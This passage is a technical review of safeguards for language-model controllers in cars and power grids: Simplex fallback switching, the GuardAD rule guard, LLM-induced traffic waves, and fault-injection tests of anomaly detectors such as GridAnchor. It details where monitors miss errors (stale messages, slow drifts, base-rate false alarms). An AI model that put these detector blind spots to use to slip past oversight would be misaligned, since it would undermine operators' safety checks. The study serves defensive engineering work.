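The system can take control away from the language model instead of correcting individual commands. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from a capable but unverified controller to a simple, verifiable backup when the system approaches an unsafe state (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design because realistic systems with learned components still cannot be completely verified.

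The backup doesn't depend on a diagnosis of why the model failed. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a version called Black-Box Simplex works even when the main controller's internals are unavailable. It therefore suits a carmaker whose supplier provides only the model's outputs.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Yang and colleagues propose switching rules based on safety boundaries. At 25 metres per second, the boundary lies 65 metres before the stopped car. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car may travel 2.5 metres between checks, so the switching threshold has to be at least 67.5 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error.

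The system also needs a rule for returning control to the model. Braking shortens the stopping distance, so the car soon appears to have more than enough room to stop. If the monitor then hands control back and the model still outputs 25 metres per second, the car accelerates until the monitor switches to the backup again. A designer can prevent this by leaving the backup in control until the obstacle has gone or a person intervenes.

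Like the filter, the monitor and the backup need their own information, and *Synergistic Simplex* favours different algorithms or sensors over copies of the same system. None of this helps if the obstacle appears too late. If a lorry swerves and reveals the stopped car only 40 metres ahead, the following car hits it at 62 km/h even if it brakes fully at once. To avoid the crash, it would have had to drive more slowly or keep a larger gap behind the lorry.

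### GuardAD and its low starting point

A guard can also prompt the model to revise its action. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that detects road users in the front camera image and applies rules such as "if a cyclist is approaching in front, stop or slow down". Weighted rules over the last four steps help the system recognise hazards that develop over time. If the driving model's action violates a rule, GuardAD adds the rule to the prompt and queries the same model again.

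In the CARLA driving simulator, GuardAD raised the share of routes that a driving model, DriveLM, completed successfully from 8.46 to 12.32 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a relative gain of 46 per cent. The guarded car still failed on almost 88 per cent of routes, and the guard eliminated only about one failure in 24. Because DriveLM performed so poorly, the test provides little evidence of how much GuardAD would improve a good driving model. A good model would already avoid many simple errors, and the rules might not cover its remaining failures.

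A separate comparison shows what is lost when the guard does not override the model. Zhang and colleagues tested DriveLM on accident cases and had GPT-4o judge whether DriveLM's answers would lead to an accident. GPT-4o also scored the quality of the answers out of 100.

| Response to a rule violation | Judged accident rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 42.4 |
| GuardAD asks the model again | 35.6% | 52.2 |
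| Conservative fallback, such as stopping | 28.7% | 38.2 |

These results are a language model's judgements of answers rather than measurements of moving cars. By those judgements, the fallback prevented more accidents but lowered the quality score. More than a quarter of the cases still ended in an accident, perhaps because the rules missed the danger or stopping didn't avoid it.

In a small test with a physical vehicle connected to a simulator, a pedestrian ran into the lane, and a human driver collided in 7 of 20 trials. Zhang and colleagues then gave the recorded observations to DriveLM, which would have collided in 13 of the trials on its own and in 8 with GuardAD. They counted a collision as avoided if the system called for a stop within the 2.5 seconds before impact. This criterion would be too generous at motorway speed, because stopping from 25 metres per second takes 4.7 seconds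 with the brakes assumed here.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GuardAD depends on accurate detection of road users. It also raised DriveLM's average decision time on a large server from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 44 metres in 1.77 seconds, then needs another 65 metres to stop. Asking the model again can improve its decisions, but because of this delay, a fast filter or backup still has to prevent the collision.

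### Safe cars in unstable traffic

Safeguards that protect each car may still leave the traffic as a whole unstable. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) studied this by simulating 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long, as in a 2008 experiment with human drivers. The language model GLM-4-Flash controlled each car and could change its target speed by up to 2 metres per second every half second. Conventional braking rules took over when the gap between cars became dangerously small.

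The cars soon formed stop-and-go waves. Their speeds had a standard deviation of 2.12 metres per second, compared with less than 0.001 when a conventional car-following model drove all the cars. The average speed fell from 7.8 to 5.4 metres per second.

The written reasons for the decisions looked sensible. At one moment, three cars were 5.0 to 5.5 metres behind the cars ahead and closing slowly. Two slowed by 0.1 metres per second to keep a comfortable gap, while the third sped up by 0.5 metres per second to reach its target speed. In one run, at least two cars in similar situations changed speed in opposite directions in about 18 per cent of the decision steps.

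Qi and Guan argue that these small differences gradually narrowed the gaps between cars until the braking rules took effect. In one run, the most affected car's gap shrank from 5.8 to 4.4 metres in 5.4 seconds. The car then braked at 2.3 metres per second squared, and the disturbance travelled backwards through the traffic.

Random noise in conventional cars produced a much smaller spread in speed, at most 0.37 metres per second in the main comparisons. Making the language model's word choice less random hardly reduced the spread it produced. This is a problem for the stability template, which treats the model's error as an outside disturbance, because each model's next choice depended on the traffic that earlier choices had created.

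The effect depended on traffic density. With 22 cars on the ring, traffic broke down in 6 of 11 runs when the language model drove five cars, and in all ten runs when it drove six. With only ten cars on the ring, traffic kept flowing even when it drove all of them.

The safety rules still prevented collisions. In a test with one random starting point, the software counted no collisions with the full rules, 84 with a softer version and 7,848 with a minimal version. The last count is so high that it presumably includes the same overlaps many times. The speed spread was also larger with the minimal rules, at 3.0 metres per second. This partly conflicts with the explanation that the braking rules amplify the waves, and Qi and Guan did not test the individual thresholds.

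Human drivers also produced stop-and-go waves in the 2008 experiment, so the problem isn't unique to language models. The instructions may also have contributed, because Qi and Guan told the model to drive at roughly 30 km/h and that it didn't need to be precise. They tested only one model, with prompts in Chinese. They estimated that a five-minute simulation took 10 to 15 hours, which is roughly ten seconds per answer. That is too slow to give a real car a decision every half second.

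A residual detector in each car would not have raised an alarm as long as the car carried out its commands. Du and Chan recommend combining filters in each vehicle with guarantees for the whole network. Qi and Guan expect a language model to cause less instability if it only adjusts the settings of a conventional car-following controller, because the controller would smooth out the model's changes. They have not yet compared the two designs.

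## Testing detectors on planted errors

Qi and Guan found the stop-and-go waves only because they let the language model drive for several simulated minutes. A detector also needs to be tested in a running loop to see which wrong outputs it catches, how soon it catches them, and whether the plant stays safe afterwards.

### Why developers plant errors

Waiting for the model to make mistakes is often impractical because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out for messages between language-model agents. Someone must also find and label the errors that occur naturally. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) therefore inserts false statements into correct material, which gives an exact label for every error.

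In Bahi and Masrur's simulated power grid, the dispatcher issued one unsafe command in 52 days when nobody planted errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector catches at least 90 per cent of such commands, a developer would need it to catch 29 in a row, because $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. At one every 52 days, waiting for 29 unsafe commands would take about four years.

### Setting up the test

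The developer first has to define "wrong" with an operational tolerance, the largest deviation the operator can accept. For Bahi and Masrur, a voltage claim is wrong if it is off by more than 1 per cent of the nominal value (200 volts on their 20-kilovolt grid), and a power claim is wrong if it is off by more than 10 per cent of the device's rating. A command is wrong if it exceeds a device's limits, or if it pushes a voltage clearly out of range even though a reference controller finds a safe command in the same situation. The dispatcher's message is also wrong if it misstates the command's effects or the software can't read it.

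The number of errors depends strongly on the tolerance. Without any planted errors, the forecaster in this study got 0.46 per cent of its load values wrong. Halving the tolerance raised this to 3.3 per cent, and doubling the tolerance lowered it to 0.016 per cent. A reasonable forecast can also count as wrong, because it is compared with the outcome.

Next, the developer plants an error at the point where a real one would enter the system. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes software that does this by intercepting a language model's instruction to another program and replacing one value with a wrong but valid one, such as a date shifted by 180 days. The software logs both versions. In the motorway example, it would replace "changes lane" with "keeps its lane" before the forecast reaches either the controller or the detector.

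The other components then have to work with the false message, because their reactions are part of the test. If a second component also makes an error, the developer can run that component again with the correct input. If the second error disappears, the planted error caused it.

The test also needs a comparison without a language model. *Alpha* (2026), a test system for simulated robot arms, exposes a scripted controller to the same faults as the language model. When the actuators slipped, both performed worse by the same amount, so the language model did not cause that loss. Where the results differed, the cause was converting the model's answers into a strict data format, not the model's spatial reasoning.

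For each planted error, the developer records whether an alarm sounded, how long the alarm took and what happened to the plant. Recording the effect on the plant requires a closed loop, in which the simulated plant carries out the commands that result from the error.

### A power grid with three learned agents

Bahi and Masrur's preprint, published in November 2026, follows most of this procedure. It simulates a rural power feeder with 97 connection points, called buses, in 15-minute steps. The feeder has far more wind and solar capacity than its customers need, so voltages often rise too high. Without control, at least one voltage would be outside the permitted range in 31 per cent of the steps.

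The forecaster, the estimator and the dispatcher run in sequence. The estimator uses the forecast as well as the measurements. The dispatcher, a small language model, reads the forecast and the estimate, then sets how much to charge the batteries and how much renewable power to curtail (leave unused).

On test days, the software started a planted error in one in ten of the steps when none was already in progress. Each error lasted between 15 minutes and an hour and affected one component's message. The eight error types included values drawn at random from past data, wrong units, reversed signs, values swapped between two places, old messages sent again, slow drifts and stated effects that contradicted the command. Of the messages counted in the comparison, 3.7 per cent contained a planted error or an error that had spread from one.

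Bahi and Masrur compared several detectors on these messages, including the classical residual test discussed earlier and an autoencoder. Another detector, the self-consistency check, recomputes each forecast and estimate with five separately trained networks and draws five answers from the dispatcher. GridAnchor, their own detector, is a neural network with 156,000 parameters. Its inputs are the disagreements among the messages, the measurements and a simplified grid model, and it learned from planted errors which ones matter. Bahi and Masrur set every detector's threshold by conformal calibration.

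The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The last column shows the share of wrong messages that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Detector | All messages | Forecasts | Estimates | Dispatch | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical residual test | 0.576 | 0.357 | 0.874 | 0.605 | 57.6% |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 | 77.4% |
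| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 | 67.8% |
| Self-consistency, tolerances known | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 | 86.2% |
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 | 81.4% |

GridAnchor's lead over the autoencoder is not statistically significant, and the self-consistency check outperforms GridAnchor when given the tolerances. The differences between the three kinds of message are more informative than the overall ranking.

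GridAnchor is best at detecting errors in estimates and dispatch messages because physics constrains both. For example, if the dispatcher predicts that the highest voltage will be 1.03 times the nominal value, a grid model can calculate the effect of the dispatcher's command and show whether the prediction is wrong. The classical test also uses physics, but it has no comparable check of a command's predicted effects.

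Forecasts are different, because the measurements give little information about the load at a single bus. The self-consistency check scores 0.986 on planted forecast errors because the software alters only the original forecast. The five recomputed forecasts stay correct, so any planted change stands out. A real mistake would often affect all five networks, since they learned from the same data. The planted errors therefore make this method look much better than it is. When the forecaster made its own errors, the check flagged only 19 per cent of the wrong load values, fewer than GridAnchor's 27 per cent.

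The check also does poorly on dispatch messages. If the dispatcher receives a false forecast, all five of its answers are based on that forecast and can agree on the same mistake.

### How the tolerance changes the ranking

Some planted errors, such as a 150-volt shift in a voltage, changed a message by less than the tolerance. The message still counted as correct, so an alarm on it counted as false. Such messages made up 7.6 per cent of the correct ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, they caused all of the self-consistency check's false alarms and 95 per cent of the autoencoder's, but only 48 per cent of GridAnchor's.

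GridAnchor was trained on labels based on the tolerances, but the other detectors had no information about them. Bahi and Masrur therefore built a second version of the self-consistency check that ignores deviations within the tolerance. This raised the check's overall score from 0.830 to 0.874. The same change did not help the autoencoder.

Whether these small deviations should count as errors depends on the operator. An alarm for a 150-volt shift is a nuisance if the grid can tolerate the shift, but the shift could also be an early sign of a component starting to fail. Developers comparing detectors should first check which ones were trained with the test's definition of error.

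### Old messages and slow drifts

GridAnchor is poor at detecting errors that fit the physics. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.224 for messages that repeat old values, 0.438 for slow drifts, and 0.577 for messages in which the dispatcher misstated the effects of its command. The self-consistency check stayed above 0.93 for every type of error, again because its recomputed answers did not contain the planted error. These scores compare each type with messages from undisturbed steps, so small changes within the tolerance could not cause false alarms.

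A forecast that is an hour old is hard to detect because its values still fit one another. The same could happen on the motorway if the language model repeated its description from two seconds earlier. All the positions would be consistent with one another, but the car would have travelled 60 metres since then. A time stamp reveals a message that arrives late, but not a new message that the model writes with outdated content.

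When a drift grew to eight times the normal error of a claim, GridAnchor flagged 27 per cent of the affected messages, while the best of the other detectors flagged all of them. This gap overstates GridAnchor's weakness, because only 27 per cent of these messages contained a claim outside the tolerance, and GridAnchor was trained not to flag most of the others.

GridAnchor's performance on drifts was also unreliable. When Bahi and Masrur trained it three times, with different random starting values and different planted errors, its score for drifts ranged from 0.116 to 0.902. A developer who trained and tested it only once could have concluded that it detects drifts very well or hardly at all.

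GridAnchor also needs examples of drifts and old messages during training. When Bahi and Masrur left drifts out of the training data, their best version's score on drifts fell from 0.902 to 0.237. Leaving out old messages lowered its score on them from 0.174 to 0.043. For each of the other six types, leaving it out changed its score by less than 0.05, presumably because those errors contradict the physics in similar ways. A good result on eight planted types is therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch a ninth type that, like drifts and old messages, fits the physics.

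### False alarms next to a wrong claim

A planted error can make correct claims look suspicious. GridAnchor's conformal thresholds allowed a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent for individual claims. The measured rate was 5.07 per cent in steps without a planted error, but 16.7 per cent for correct claims in the same step as a wrong one.

This happens because a residual compares two quantities. If the forecast is wrong and the voltage estimate is right, the disagreement counts against both. The calibration data came from steps in which every claim was correct, so correct claims beside a wrong one are not exchangeable with them. The guarantee therefore fails when a step contains an error, which is when the operator needs the detector.

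A second safeguard failed for the same reason. GridAnchor tests hundreds of claims in every step and uses a procedure designed to keep the share of false flags at 10 per cent on average, but in steps with a planted error the average was 47 per cent. An alarm is therefore more reliable as a sign that something is wrong than as a guide to which value is wrong. GridAnchor did better at locating the source of the error, and correctly identified the component where it began in 82 per cent of the affected steps.

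The classical test's threshold, by contrast, was too high. It was a chi-square threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but it produced only 0.9 per cent because the real deviations did not follow the normal distribution the test assumes. With a threshold this high, the test misses errors that it would catch with a correctly set one. The scores in the table don't reflect this, because the classical test used the conformal threshold there.

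### When wrong messages are rare

GridAnchor caught 81.4 per cent of wrong messages at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 3.7 per cent of messages wrong, as in the test, the share of justified alarms is

$$\frac{0.037 \times 0.814}{0.037 \times 0.814 + 0.963 \times 0.01} \approx 0.76$$

If only 0.1 per cent of messages are wrong, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.814}{0.001 \times 0.814 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.075$$

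The three components send 288 messages a day. At the lower error rate, the operator would get about three false alarms a day and one justified alarm every four days. False alarms waste time and reduce trust, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that people may then ignore the justified ones.

For half the alarms to be justified, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.08 per cent without catching fewer errors. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer intrusion detection. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers in that field still lack a clear understanding of how low the rate has to be.

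The figure of 7.5 per cent may be slightly too pessimistic for GridAnchor. Almost half of its false alarms came from messages that a planted error had changed by less than the tolerance. Such messages would become rarer if errors did. If both fell in the same proportion, the false-alarm rate would drop to about 0.6 per cent, but the share of justified alarms would still be only about 12 per cent.

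The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the share of wrong messages. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that this share affects measures based on precision but not those based only on the detection and false-alarm rates. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events but warns that they mislead if the test contains too many such events. GridAnchor's score of 0.846 therefore applies only to a test with 3.7 per cent wrong messages. A supplier should report the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, so that the customer can repeat the calculation with a realistic share of errors.

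### What happened to the grid

The residual test protected the grid almost perfectly when Bahi and Masrur let the simulated plant carry out the commands, although it looks weak in these comparisons.

In these runs, an alarm from any of the detectors triggered the same fixed sequence. The system replaced the suspicious forecast with the last value that had passed the check, recalculated the voltages if necessary and asked the dispatcher again. If the new command was still suspicious, a repair step changed it as little as possible to keep the predicted voltages within limits. This step works like a safety filter that is active only after an alarm. For comparison, an always-on safety filter checked every command without a detector.

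The runs covered 16 days, with about 126 planted errors in each run. A bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step.

| Protection | Bus-steps outside the voltage limits | Wrong commands carried out per run | Energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| Classical residual test and repair | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Autoencoder and repair | 0.0119% | 6.3 | 38.8 MWh |
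| Self-consistency and repair | 0.0009% | 0.3 | 40.1 MWh |
| GridAnchor and repair | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Always-on safety filter | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |

Without protection, about 104 bus-steps per run were outside the limits. With the classical test, one bus-step was outside the limits across all three runs, or 0.0002 per cent. The autoencoder detected far more wrong messages than the classical test but let more wrong commands through. None of the differences between GridAnchor and the other detectors with repair was statistically significant over 16 days.

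The classical test did worst on forecasts, but many of the errors it missed were probably harmless. Only 3 of the 257 errors planted in the forecaster and estimator led to an unsafe command, and most unsafe commands came from errors planted in the dispatcher. A command that pushes voltages far out of range is also easier to recognise than a slightly wrong load at one bus. A detector's score across all messages can therefore be a poor guide to plant safety.

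The classical test received the forecasts and estimates as additional inputs and worked together with the repair step, so this result does not show that an existing residual detector is enough. A detector that receives only measurements and executed commands would still miss a wrong command, because the command cancels out of its residual.

The always-on filter also kept every voltage within limits, but it curtailed 50.0 megawatt-hours, about 50 per cent more than GridAnchor. This is probably because its safety margin restricts every command, including those that are already safe, while GridAnchor repaired the command in only 6.4 per cent of the steps. However, a missed alarm can't disable the filter, so a grid operator's choice depends partly on how much renewable energy this extra protection is worth. The filter also can't identify which component made the error.

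The repair step needed its own calibration. Bahi and Masrur first calculated its voltage margin from situations with correct voltage estimates, which gave 0.17 per cent of the nominal voltage. This margin was meant to cover the prediction error in 95 per cent of cases, but it covered only 33 per cent of the steps in which a repair took place, when the system was often working with replaced or reconstructed voltages. A new margin, calculated from actual repairs, was almost four times as large. It covered 95.6 per cent of the repairs on the test days, but only 84 per cent when the error was in the forecaster or estimator.

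Delay mattered little in this study. GridAnchor raised its first alarm within the same 15-minute step in nearly every case, and its calculation took about 4 milliseconds. The self-consistency check took 100 milliseconds, which is irrelevant on this grid but could matter in a car. GridAnchor missed 2.1 per cent of the planted errors entirely. Average delays usually leave out missed errors, so a developer should always report the miss rate alongside the average delay.

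### From planted errors to real ones

Bahi and Masrur state most of the study's limits themselves. They used two simulated feeders and no field data. The plant simulation was both the reference for judging which claims were wrong and the source of the detectors' grid model. The repair step's voltage errors came almost entirely from the estimates rather than from this model. On a real feeder with inaccurate cable data, every physical check would have to tolerate larger deviations.

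The dispatcher is also very different from the models in a car. It has 0.83 million parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of the judges tested in CARLA. It was trained from scratch to imitate a conventional controller and uses a vocabulary of 31 symbols. It can put a wrong number in a command, but because it takes no images or ordinary text as input, it can't make visual errors such as mistaking a stopped car for an empty road.

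The use of planted errors is perhaps the most important limit of the test, because the forecaster's own errors were much harder to detect. When Bahi and Masrur included these errors in the scoring, the share of wrong messages rose to 9.1 per cent. A higher share would normally raise the area under the precision-recall curve, but GridAnchor's fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's from 0.837 to 0.489.

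A similar gap appears in other fields. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on errors planted in restored images, giving it each image along with the measurement it was based on. The detector scored a false image above a correct one 91 per cent of the time when the planted error contradicted the measurement, but 77 per cent of the time when the error was compatible with it. For the real outputs of restoration models, the figure was 73 per cent. The paper describes this as successful transfer, but a developer who had tested only contradictory errors would have expected much better results.

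Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, also warn that results on synthetic errors may not hold for natural ones. They describe a compromise in which testers withhold information and let the model produce the error itself. A driving test could remove the camera image, as DriveBench did, and record the answers the model still gives. This is a fairer test of self-consistency because several copies of the model may make the same mistake. But the results still apply mainly to errors caused by missing information.

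*OptArgus* (2026) tests a detector for errors in the mathematical models that language models write for optimisation problems. It tests the detector on correct, planted and natural cases separately. The natural set contains 6,292 outputs, produced by 13 language models on the same 484 problems. Each natural output is labelled as a whole, because it can contain several connected errors that are difficult to separate. A carmaker could build a similar set by running its current language model on recorded trips, since the rest of each recording shows what the other cars did. The natural set shows whether the detector finds the errors the model really makes, and the planted set provides enough of the rare and dangerous ones.

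### Tests with vehicles

Tests of this kind are less advanced for cars. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of vision-language-action models for driving, notes that existing tools for planting faults target the driving system in general rather than the part that handles language.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) provides a general tool for planting errors. The researchers simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with planted errors in the car's description of other vehicles. The errors included missing vehicles, invented vehicles, wrong positions and delayed information. The car collided in about 1 per cent of the crossings without planted errors. Planted errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision, and missing vehicles multiplied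 them by 5.2.

Delaying the information by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the line of cross traffic raised the odds to about six times normal, while doing the same with the third vehicle reduced them to a quarter of normal. Results like these can help a developer set error tolerances based on physical consequences. In this scenario, the limit for delay would be below 0.58 seconds.

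Nascimento and colleagues also report that the errors reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle, but this result is doubtful. In half of the test conditions, the software made one random draw at the start of each run, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent of planting an error, so only about 18 per cent of these runs contained one. Even if every such error had reduced the distance from the normal 8.6 metres to zero, the average reduction would have been about 1.6 metres, which is less than the reported 1.73 metres. Something besides the planted errors therefore seems to have differed between the two groups of runs. A developer can check for such a difference by running the planting software with the error probability set to zero, which should give the same results as the normal runs.

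The study included no language model and no anomaly detector. A test for the motorway example could combine its method with the one used on the power grid. The software would replace a correct forecast of "changes lane" with "keeps its lane" two seconds before the third car starts to move. The developer would record the time of the first alarm, the smallest gap and the hardest braking, then repeat the run with the correct forecast and with a conventional predictor that makes the same mistake. By the earlier calculation, a residual test of the third car's position should raise its alarm about 3.4 seconds after the false forecast. If the rear car avoids a collision in all of 300 such runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below 1 per cent, but only for lane changes like those simulated.
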